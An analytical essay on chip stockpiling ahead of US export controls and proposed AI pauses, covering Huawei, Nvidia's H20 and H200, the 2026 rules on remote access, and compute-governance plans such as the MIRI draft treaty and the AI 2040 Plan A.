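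On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced rules covering these chips, due to take effect 30 days later. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance had already ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. On 24 October it disclosed that Washington had made the rules effective immediately, which cut the notice period to about a week. It is unclear how many of the 2024 chips Nvidia delivered in time.

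Not all of the $5 billion counts as stockpiling, because Nvidia's chips were scarce in 2023 and large customers everywhere had good reason to order a year ahead. The attempt to bring deliveries forward is better evidence of a rush, though some of the hurry was Nvidia's. Like Sinn's oil owner, Nvidia expected to lose customers, but it had less reason to hurry because it could use the same production capacity to supply other buyers. It also told Lim that the controls would have no meaningful effect in the near term.

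### Memory and chipmaking machines in 2024

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. By August 2024 the industry expected Washington to restrict it, and the controls came that December. According to a Reuters report published by Asia Financial, Huawei, Baidu and Chinese start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early in the year. Reuters' sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. They did not say how many chips were ordered or delivered.

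The 30% share is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it seems. Only three companies made HBM in quantity. Micron had stopped selling it to China the year before, and SK Hynix was concentrating on more advanced types, which American AI companies had largely booked. Even Chinese buyers who wanted HBM for immediate use would have had to buy from Samsung, and this alone would have raised China's share. They mostly bought HBM2E, which was two generations behind the best. Because the newest memory was so scarce, they could have chosen HBM2E either to stockpile or to use immediately.

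It is also hard to tell how much of China's buying of chipmaking machines was stockpiling. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography equipment, rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024. The Dutch government had announced in June 2023 that exports of some of these machines would need a licence from September, so buyers had a reason to hurry. But ASML explained the increase mainly by older Chinese orders, which it could now fill because customers elsewhere were taking fewer machines. Some of those older orders may also have been stockpiling, placed out of fear of earlier controls.

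### The H20 in early 2025

Nvidia replaced the H800 with the H20, which it launched in the first half of 2024. The H20 had roughly a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth for inference (running a trained model), according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a Nikkei Asia report republished by KrASIA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 in case Washington stopped H20 shipments as well.

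The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. One of KrASIA's sources said that the three companies had asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered by the end of May if possible. Another KrASIA source put the rush orders at more than $12 billion.

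These figures are compatible. *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025) reports that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion. That is about $12,000 each, and at that price $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million chips. Companies other than the three may have ordered the rest.

Nvidia delivered far fewer H20s than were on order. According to KrASIA, several billion dollars' worth had shipped by early April 2025, when the Trump administration announced that the chip would need an export licence. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, less than a third of the $16 billion on order. At $12,000 each, that is about 380,000 chips. The analysts estimated that Nvidia had sold an average of $3 billion of H20s a quarter in 2024, so the rush brought in perhaps 130,000 chips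 beyond the earlier pace. The true number is probably smaller, because the H20 was not on sale for the whole of 2024 and its normal quarterly sales must have been above $3 billion.

The H20's weakness reduces the figure further. By the ratios in KrASIA, 130,000 H20s could do the training work of about 13,000 H100s.

### Stockpiling or growing demand

Chinese companies had another reason to want H20s in early 2025. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model that businesses of all sizes wanted to run. In February Tencent began adding it to WeChat, its messaging app, which greatly increased Tencent's need for computing power. Later that month Nolan cited a Reuters report whose sources attributed the surge in orders mainly to demand for DeepSeek's model, not to fear of new rules. After the April restrictions, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company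 told Nikkei that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling H20s in advance.

Both accounts come from interested parties. Buyers and sellers have reason to play down stockpiling before a ban, because an open rush might persuade Washington to act sooner. Once a ban is in place, executives have reason to say they saw it coming, because that makes them look better.

According to The Information, Nvidia's sales in China came to $17 billion in the year to 26 January 2025, or about $4.25 billion a quarter. Orders of $16 billion in one quarter were nearly four times that. By this rough comparison, DeepSeek would have had to nearly quadruple ordinary demand to explain all the orders. If it had doubled demand, it would explain $8.5 billion of them and leave $7.5 billion for other causes.

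Customers also place orders for later delivery, as they did in 2023, which could explain part of the remainder. But the three companies wanted a year's supply within a couple of months, which is hard to explain by growth alone. They had also started preparing before DeepSeek's success. Fear of a ban was probably a large part of the motive, although the evidence does not show exactly how large.

A precise share may not exist, because growing demand makes stockpiling cheaper. In the rule *p* × *v* > *k*, a company that will need the chips within a few months anyway has a very low cost *k* of buying early. If *k* falls from 10 to 2 and *v* stays at 50, the lowest probability of a ban *p* at which buying early is justified falls from 20% to 4%. The executive who spoke to Nikkei reasoned similarly, asking "why not?" since the H20 was still legal and performed well.

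Export controls also remove one of the usual signs of stockpiling, a drop in purchases once the limit begins. A Chinese company that stops buying H20s after a ban may be unable to get them. TSMC (2020) reported that its revenue fell by 6.5% in October 2020, the first full month without Huawei, but that fall reflected the loss of a customer and is not evidence of whether Huawei had stockpiled chips.

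Idle chips would be much better evidence of stockpiling. The closest available evidence is in Huawei's accounts, which show that goods stayed in its inventories for an average of 111 days in 2019, 34 days longer than in 2018. No comparable figure is available for the AI chips that the internet companies bought.

Sales and trade data can mislead as well. In its filings, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025 to Singapore, but it shipped less than 2% there, because many customers use Singapore to handle invoices. Customs data avoid this problem by recording where goods cross a border, but national totals do not show which company bought a chip or whether it is in use. The Council on Foreign Relations compared China's 2018 trade figures with the reports about Huawei and found the claim of a big stockpile plausible, but such a comparison cannot measure the stockpile.

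### How long the stocks lasted

Huawei's phone chips ran out quickly. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said in August 2020 that production of its best phone processors would end on 15 September and that its phones already had no chip supply, according to Fortune (2020). An analyst quoted in *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) expected the stock to run out in the first half of 2021. Barrett blames the rush to buy chips for a 61.5% fall in Huawei's cash flow in 2020, to $5.4 billion, and judges that the rush did little for phone sales.

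The stock for base stations lasted longer. Huawei told Chinese phone networks that it had enough components to build stations through 2021 and beyond. The claim was believable, since Chinese carriers had put up 690,000 5G stations in about a year and Huawei had won more than half of their 2020 orders. Assuming each station needed three Tiangang chips, two million would last Huawei a little under two years. Phones used far more chips, because Huawei had shipped 240 million phones in 2019 and each needed its own processor.

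TechCentral reported that, despite the stockpile, shortages of secondary components might force Huawei to use less efficient Chinese ones even in its base stations. It also reported that the company had promised to compensate carriers for part of the cost of the extra electricity.

Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* gives revenue of 636.8 billion yuan, about 29% less than in 2020, and describes its business supplying phone networks as stable. Not all of the fall came from the chip controls, because Huawei had sold its budget phone brand, Honor, in late 2020 and its phones had been losing foreign customers since Google's withdrawal. The stockpile seems to have protected the part of the company that needed relatively few chips, but delayed the damage to its phone business by little more than half a year.

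Huawei's stock of phone processors shrank with every phone it sold, but an AI chip stays in a data centre and keeps working. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei in 2025 that many large models still relied on H100s and H800s that their owners had bought earlier. Those purchases were by then about a year and a half old or more. How long a stockpile of AI chips lasts therefore depends on how soon its owner needs more chips, or better ones.

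A stockpile runs out sooner when demand is growing. A company that normally adds 100,000 chips a year and has stockpiled another 100,000 can keep expanding at that pace for one year after a ban. If it now wants to add 200,000 a year, the same stockpile lasts six months. Lee warned that running out of H100s and H800s would seriously hinder the training of advanced models.

The H20 purchases let the three companies carry on for a while. An executive at one of their suppliers said the clients were "very calm" after the April restrictions and had not changed their ambitious plans for new data centres. Besides stockpiling, the companies were looking for chips outside China and testing Chinese ones.

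Samsung's memory may have mattered more than its age suggests, because Huawei used HBM2E in its Ascend AI chip while Chinese manufacturers were still trying to produce the older HBM2. A stockpile of Korean memory would have let Huawei keep making Ascends after the memory controls began. The internet companies could then buy Ascends instead of H20s, so stockpiling a component before one control can weaken a later control on a different product.

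The controls still had an effect. Huawei's phone business shrank, and most of the H20s on order never arrived that spring. Stockpiling delayed part of the effect, and the delay seems to have been longest where the buyer needed few units or could keep using the ones it had.

### How much warning to give

Critics of advance notice can point to the chip controls of October 2023. The US government gave Nvidia's customers 30 days' notice, Nvidia tried to use the time to send them chips meant for the following year, and the government ended the notice period early. Any chip that arrives during a notice period weakens the control for as long as the chip works. A government that wants to limit a rival's stock of computing power therefore has a strong reason to put its rules into effect immediately.

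Industry and allied governments also have reasons to want advance notice. A Commerce Department official said the 120-day exemption of May 2020 was meant to reduce the rule's effect on industry, according to Export Compliance Daily. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that the department was specifically concerned about harm to foreign manufacturers that had already begun making chips to Huawei's designs. Advanced chips take roughly three months to produce, so 120 days was about enough to finish them. Without the exemption, a foreign government would have forced TSMC to scrap work that was legal when it started. The United States depends on TSMC, Samsung and ASML to make its controls effective, and such surprises would give them good reason to use less American technology.

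The two sides disagree less about May 2020 than about other cases. The exemption covered work already under way but gave Huawei no time to place new orders. Huawei had been enlarging its orders since late 2019, however, so TSMC had more of its chips in production on 15 May and the exemption covered more of them than it otherwise would have.

This early buying makes it harder to prevent stockpiling by shortening the official notice. Huawei started stockpiling parts at least five months before its blacklisting, and buyers of Samsung's memory started most of a year before the controls. H20 buyers were preparing by the end of 2024 for a rule that came in April 2025. In each case, buyers expected the limit long before Washington announced it. Secrecy would help, but it is hard to keep when a rule needs the cooperation of foreign governments and a few large companies.

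Abolishing notice could bring some purchases forward. Buyers who can count on 30 days' warning can wait for the announcement and spend nothing if the rule never comes, but without notice they have to act on rumours. Whether these early purchases would outweigh the chips that arrive during a notice period depends largely on how many chips the factories can supply in that time. In about three months in early 2025, Nvidia filled less than a third of the $16 billion in orders, so another month's notice would have let in more chips, but far fewer than had been ordered.

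The US government can also consult companies after a rule takes effect. The May 2020 rule was exempt from the usual requirement to invite comments in advance, and the Commerce Department accepted comments until 14 July. This let companies ask for changes without giving Huawei two more months to stockpile, although a supplier whose goods the rule covered would have had to wait for relief.

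## The 2026 rush for overseas computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent time on Nvidia chips that American rules did not let them buy. They used the chips over the internet, through other companies' data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia. When tighter rules began to look likely that month, some Chinese companies reportedly tried to reserve more of this capacity. Within days, a new American rule limited the use of the chips as well as their sale, so reserving them early gave little protection.

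### Why renting stayed possible

The gap came from the wording of an October 2023 rule, which barred exporters from sending advanced AI chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover a data centre that bought chips for itself and rented them to a Chinese company. Older advice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, suggested that such renting was legal. BIS had told companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of American AI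 chips.

Some Chinese companies bought the chips through subsidiaries abroad instead of renting. At the end of May 2026, BIS said in published guidance that sellers need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. The 2023 rule had already covered such buyers, although Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) described the guidance as a change in the rules. The guidance mainly made enforcement look more likely. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that BIS had to issue it because the agency had not been enforcing some of its controls. One unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that subsidiaries had probably acquired hundreds of thousands of chips, but that figure is a guess.

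After May, renting from a data centre with no Chinese owner was the safer way to get the best chips. In January the House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate cloud access to restricted technology, but the Senate had not voted on it. Chinese tenants therefore had about ten months' warning that their rentals might be limited.

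### From rumour to rule in November 2026

Nvidia tightened its own terms before the government did. By 9 November it was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on the cloud companies it supplied, as Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

That week a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to how Chinese companies obtained its chips. On 12 November Reuters published the main account of the rush, which appeared in The Business Times as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) and in Hindustan Times. Three unnamed people told Reuters that Chinese companies feared the scandal would help the remote-access bill pass the Senate. A large cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure capacity overseas, and other companies had asked data centre operators about reserving some. Smaller AI labs were thinking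 of approaching the big rental companies in Southeast Asia.

Those discussions and enquiries don't show how much capacity, if any, the companies secured. Two of Reuters' sources also said that traders in China's grey market, where restricted chips are sold without American permission, had begun to stockpile Nvidia processors because they expected tougher enforcement.

The Commerce Department imposed the limit, though the companies had been watching the Senate. The Information had already reported that the department was preparing a rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), a blog post that relied on a second-hand account of that report. The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on 16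 November, and the rule took effect on publication three days later.

The official notice period was therefore three or four days. A company that first took the threat seriously on the day of Reuters' report had a week. That is enough time to reserve capacity in an operating data centre, but not to build a new one.

### What the rule limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also covers customers from other countries under American arms embargoes. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

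BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips or 758 of the older H200s would exceed it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work across linked buildings.

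Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS chose these countries because it thought buyers there were too likely to pass chips on to China.

The rule also applies to chips that were already abroad when it took effect. For example, a data centre in Japan that bought its chips for Japanese customers would need a licence if it later rented more than the threshold amount to a Chinese lab, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

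Data centres that were already providing Chinese companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", which would hurt an operator that needs new Nvidia chips every year much more than one that already has all it wants.

The 90 days seem of little use to a company that joined the rush late, because the clause applies only to data centres that were providing the service before 19 November. A data centre whose only Chinese customer was a lab that reserved space on 12 November would qualify only if the lab was using more than 222 B300s within the week. A separate clause gives shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive. Neither clause lets a company complete a deal it had only begun to arrange, unlike the 120 days that let TSMC finish Huawei's chips in 2020.

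BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited much of this renting. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. WilmerHale notes that BIS had lobbied for the remote-access bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate renting. If BIS's reading holds, a tenant who hurried to sign in early November has no better legal claim than one who waited, though some of the earlier contracts might be safe if a court rejects that reading.

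Jones Day's summary of 1 December, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), describes the rule as in force, with the threshold and the 90 days unchanged. It says the rule also covers rented computing power used to train or supply models for Chinese companies. A Chinese lab therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a foreign company to do the training. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the text.

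### B300s for resale

On 25 November CNBC reported that companies had put an unusually large number of Nvidia chips up for sale since the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* summarizes the report, which relied on two unnamed sources and Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. Duhamel and one of the unnamed sources said sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s. Both unnamed sources thought the chips had been meant for data centres that would rent to Chinese companies. One seller had told GPU Mart that it was selling because of the new rule.

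In an index compiled by Liquid Compute, a New York start-up, the rent for a B300 also fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg that Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to rent their spare capacity to Americans, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

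The rule may not have caused the whole fall. Jain said rents were already dropping in October, before the scandal, and Nvidia's quota for its cloud partners could have freed some capacity in early November. With only two price readings, we also can't tell whether the scramble pushed the price up for a few days between them. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier, when the price was $4.55. Both named witnesses run businesses that match buyers with sellers, and news of a glut helps them attract customers.

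The resale also does not show that anyone had been stockpiling. A company planning an ordinary data centre in Malaysia with Chinese tenants would also have had chips to sell after 16 November, even if it had ordered them long before anyone expected the rule. The sales are stronger evidence that the rule reduced the value of this capacity than that companies had built it because they feared the rule.

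The loss in value depended on who held the capacity. A Chinese lab that rented 1,000 B300s for a year at $7.72 an hour, starting just before the rule took effect, would have paid about $68 million in advance. If the data centre got no licence and cut the lab off after 90 days, the lab would lose time it had paid about $51 million for. If its contract allowed it to pass the remaining time to an American company at $7.19 an hour, it would lose only about $3.5 million. The data centre's owner could also rent any unused capacity to American companies. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that demand for the company's chips far exceeded supply.

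Under the rule *p* × *v* > *k*, reserving capacity early can still be slightly worthwhile if it gives the lab 90 days of computing that it would otherwise have missed. But *v* is far smaller than it was for the H20s that Chinese companies bought in 2025, which kept working in the companies' own data centres after the restrictions began.

A rule about data centres abroad can't switch off restricted chips inside China, and it makes them more valuable by removing an alternative. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that in late November sellers there were openly offering B300 servers for up to $3.4 million, five or six times the American price. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, also describes B300 servers on sale in Shenzhen. Grey-market traders who stockpiled before the rule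 may therefore have profited while people holding chips in Southeast Asia were looking for buyers.

Most of the price increase came before the November rule, though. A B300 server cost about $1 million in China in April, when Reuters' sources blamed strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, for servers with chips of the same generation. Downing put the price at $2.8 million on 9 November. These are asking prices for equipment that may differ, so the move to $3.4 million is too small to attribute confidently to the rule.

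The mood among Chinese developers suggests the rush had not secured much. After the H20 restrictions of April 2025, an executive at a supplier had described the big internet companies as very calm. In late November 2026 Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that developers were "worried" and that the new measures, together with American efforts to stop Chinese labs copying their models, amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reported that companies building applications on existing models had noticed little. The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is only suggestive, because a supplier's executive and an investor see the industry from different positions.

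### Beijing's limits on the H200

Beijing was restricting Chinese companies' chip purchases while Washington was deciding which exports to allow. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the rule allowing it took effect on 15 January 2026, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy* (2026). The H200 is older than the B300 but still useful for training. Exporters had to show that shipments to China would not exceed half the volume going to American customers, measured in processing performance, according to the law firm Fenwick.

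In early January the Chinese government asked some technology companies to halt their H200 orders while it considered whether to allow the chips in, and on what terms. The Information reported that officials wanted to discourage companies from stockpiling before the decision, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. Their worry was reasonable, since the rush for H20s had happened less than a year earlier. Officials were also expected to make companies buy Chinese AI chips, and stockpiled H200s would have reduced demand for those.

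The request shows how a government can interrupt a rush by its own companies. Beijing can tell a Chinese buyer to stop, and a large company that depends on official goodwill has good reason to obey. American officials can only influence how much the buyer gains from hurrying or how much computing power it can obtain.

In July The Information reported that officials would allow limited purchases for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in total. By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, The Business Times). Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000. By the processing measure in the American rule, the Hong Kong stock equals about 176,000 B300s, many times the "thousands" that CNBC's sources saw on offer.

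Chinese companies wanted to use the chips immediately, although Reuters calls this a stockpile. Their own government was keeping the chips out. In October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

Fear that Washington would withdraw its permission may still have affected how fast the chips reached Hong Kong. American export rules treat the city as part of China, so a seller with that fear had a reason to ship there without waiting for Beijing. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, Mint reported. Any buyer who eventually gets the Hong Kong chips will have benefited from the early shipment, though no one quoted by Reuters described that as the plan.

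### Three million graphics cards

The year's largest orders were for a weaker product, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or about $12,000 a card. The total is more than twice the $16 billion of H20s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered in early 2025.

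The card complied with American limits, but so had the A800, H800 and H20 before Washington restricted each of them, so buyers had reason to get this one while it was still legal. They had an equally good reason to want it for immediate use. Beijing was holding up the H200, B300s in China cost several times the American price, and rental prices abroad had risen by more than half in a year. A company short of computing power would have ordered whatever it could legally get in bulk.

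Delivery dates would help show whether the companies are stockpiling or expanding normally. Demanding all three million cards within a few months, as with the H20, would suggest stockpiling, while spreading them over two years would look much more like ordinary expansion. Nvidia may also deliver far fewer cards than the companies ordered, as it did with the H20.

The November enquiries are much clearer evidence of motive, because the people who described them said the companies feared new rules, but they are much weaker evidence of quantity. The quantity of graphics cards is large, but the motive is uncertain. The chips in Hong Kong mostly show what happens when a government blocks purchases that its companies want to make. The best evidence that Chinese officials expected a rush is the request they made in January to prevent one.

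## Starting dates and baselines in proposed AI pauses

The advantage of rushing before an AI pause depends on what the pause freezes and how the limit is calculated. Some proposals set one limit for everyone, such as a maximum amount of computation per training run, which no country can raise by building more. The most detailed plan also has a fallback that resembles the 1972 missile freeze and would return each country to the share of the world's chips it held when the deal began.

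### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The signatories wanted an immediate, verifiable pause that included all the main developers. If the companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

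"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which left no notice period. The limit was the same for everyone, so OpenAI could have kept GPT-4 and its rivals could have caught up with it. But the letter gave no unit for measuring "more powerful", and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took to train, so outsiders would have struggled to check compliance. The signatories also did not ask companies to stop buying chips, so a laboratory that obeyed could have spent the pause assembling a larger cluster to use afterwards.

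The laboratories kept training. This is poor evidence on whether a credible pause would cause a rush, because companies had little reason to expect this one, so *p* was close to zero in the rule *p* × *v* > *k*.

### Limits on training runs

Later proposals measure the limit in computing operations. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on 18 November 2025. This draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

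Companies had already trained models above these limits. The MIRI researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and they describe both as only near the frontier. People could keep using current AI systems, but nobody could train another on that scale. Like a government that finished its nuclear tests before a halt, a company that finished a large training run just before the ban would have something its rivals could no longer produce.

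Owners would gain less by buying chips early. Intelligence and police agencies would locate existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would apply regardless of when the owner bought them. Owners of larger clusters could still earn money by running existing models. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored owner could do little forbidden training.

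Governments could change the 10²⁴ figure during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. The researchers expect algorithms to improve before then, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable than one trained with that many today. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

The MIRI researchers propose reaching the full agreement in stages. A staged start gives governments time to find the chips and learn to inspect them, but it also lengthens the notice period. They acknowledge that the longer governments take to reach an agreement, the more likely it is that chips will have spread and that more companies will be able to make them.

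Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to prepare the means for a pause before they need one. Their "Compute Pause Button" would halt training above a threshold. They mention two figures common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster (about the speed of 100,000 H100s). A panel of experts would revise the threshold as algorithms improved, and could lower it when a new model matched an older one's performance with less computation.

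A falling threshold gives developers a reason to train sooner, since a run that is legal this year may be illegal next year. But it also keeps the limit meaningful as training gets more efficient. The panel could reduce the incentive to hurry by lowering the threshold often and in small steps, so that each change rules out few planned runs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips with built-in limits, such as chips that would not work in runs above a set size, although they admit that some of the hardware is not ready. Chips sold before then would lack these limits unless someone could retrofit them. If governments announced the requirement years ahead, companies might stockpile unrestricted chips.

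The paper proposes a global registry of chips and a quota on chip production, which would make such a stockpile easier to see and harder to build. It also mentions seizing illicit chips. If these included old chips without the new controls, and governments could find them, buying them early would be a waste of money.

### The order of events in Plan A

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030, when companies would have created it, to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

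The deal comes several years before the main pause, in this order:

1. An American president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal with China, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo.
2. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes long negotiations before training resumes.
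3. From the early 2030s companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that the United States and China raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s development pauses again, at AI systems about as capable as the most gifted humans. Researchers use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe, and the pause lasts until about 2040.

The last two steps come from Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander wrote some of the scenario but speaks for himself in the post. Semafor reported that the plan pauses development for a couple of years, a length that fits the first halt better than the second.

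The first halt could come with long notice. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. A government that started a crash programme to develop it would reveal that it was considering a deal. The second pause is designed to come with years of notice, during which chips may accumulate legally.

### Chips bought before the deal

Under Plan A, chips that companies bought before the deal would move to licensed data centres where the other country's auditors could inspect them. New chips would go only to licensed customers, and auditors would be stationed in the chip factories. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have records of their customers.

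According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That figure depends on how many chips exist when the deal starts. If China doubled its stock beforehand and hid the same fraction, it would have twice as many chips to use in secret. An early buildup could therefore shorten the time the deal is safe, even if inspectors performed as well as the plan assumes.

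The plan's arrangements for a collapse of the deal also set a baseline. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If the deal failed, both countries would lose their new data centres, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

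Each country would then rely on chips it had kept in what the scenario calls cold storage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, gives the shares in the first two rows below. The third row is a calculation of how cold storage would change if China doubled its stock before the count and nobody else responded.

| Share of the world's computing power | United States | China | Others |
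|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal, and in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage if China doubles its stock first | 74% | 15% | 11% |

China's share nearly doubles, and the American advantage falls from 10:1 to 5:1. To restore the old ratio, the United States would also have to double its stock, adding ten times as many chips as China did. This rule would therefore reward buying early if a country thought the deal might collapse, but the reward would be small if it was confident the deal would last.

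As with missiles, a backdated count would remove most of this incentive, but the two countries would need reliable records of who owned what on the chosen date. Manufacturers' sales records could help. Forethought gives the shares but doesn't specify a counting date.

A country declaring its chip stock would have reasons both to overstate and to understate it. Declaring more chips than it owned might win it a larger cold-storage allowance, as the Soviet claim to 48 modern submarines in 1972 might have raised the Soviet baseline. Declaring fewer would leave chips for a secret project. An inflated claim would probably fail, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre. An understatement is harder to disprove, because the undeclared chips could be anywhere.

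### Chips built during the deal

From about 2030, Plan A holds back new algorithms and relies mainly on more hardware to improve AI systems. According to Davidson, Plan A assumes that the world's computing power will grow about fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033 and much more slowly after that. The total would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and 10,000 times larger by 2040.

Its authors worry about what happens to these chips if the deal collapses. They fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better versions of themselves, and they estimate that ten times as much computing power would make it go about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of *C*, the speed-up is therefore

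*C*^0.7,

because 10^0.7 is about 5. With 100 times the computing power, an explosion that would have taken a year takes about two weeks. With 10,000 times, the same formula gives a little over half a day, while Davidson says "as little as a single day". He calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder".

The formula also implies that if companies rushed to double the world's stock of computing hardware before the deal, a later intelligence explosion would go roughly 1.6 times faster. That increase matters, but it is far smaller than the 600-fold speed-up that the permitted construction would bring by 2040. On these assumptions, the timing of the first purchases matters much less than the decision to keep building. The assumptions are uncertain because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or measured how its speed depends on hardware.

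The AI Futures Project accepts this danger for two main reasons. More hardware would let researchers use large AI systems whose reasoning they can read, instead of more efficient systems that are harder to understand. Hardware is also easier than an algorithm to keep from a secret project, because algorithms can leak. According to hardlyworking1's summary of Larsen's argument, building more data centres is right only if rapid progress brings large benefits, inspection is reliable, and the two countries can be trusted to destroy the chips if the deal fails.

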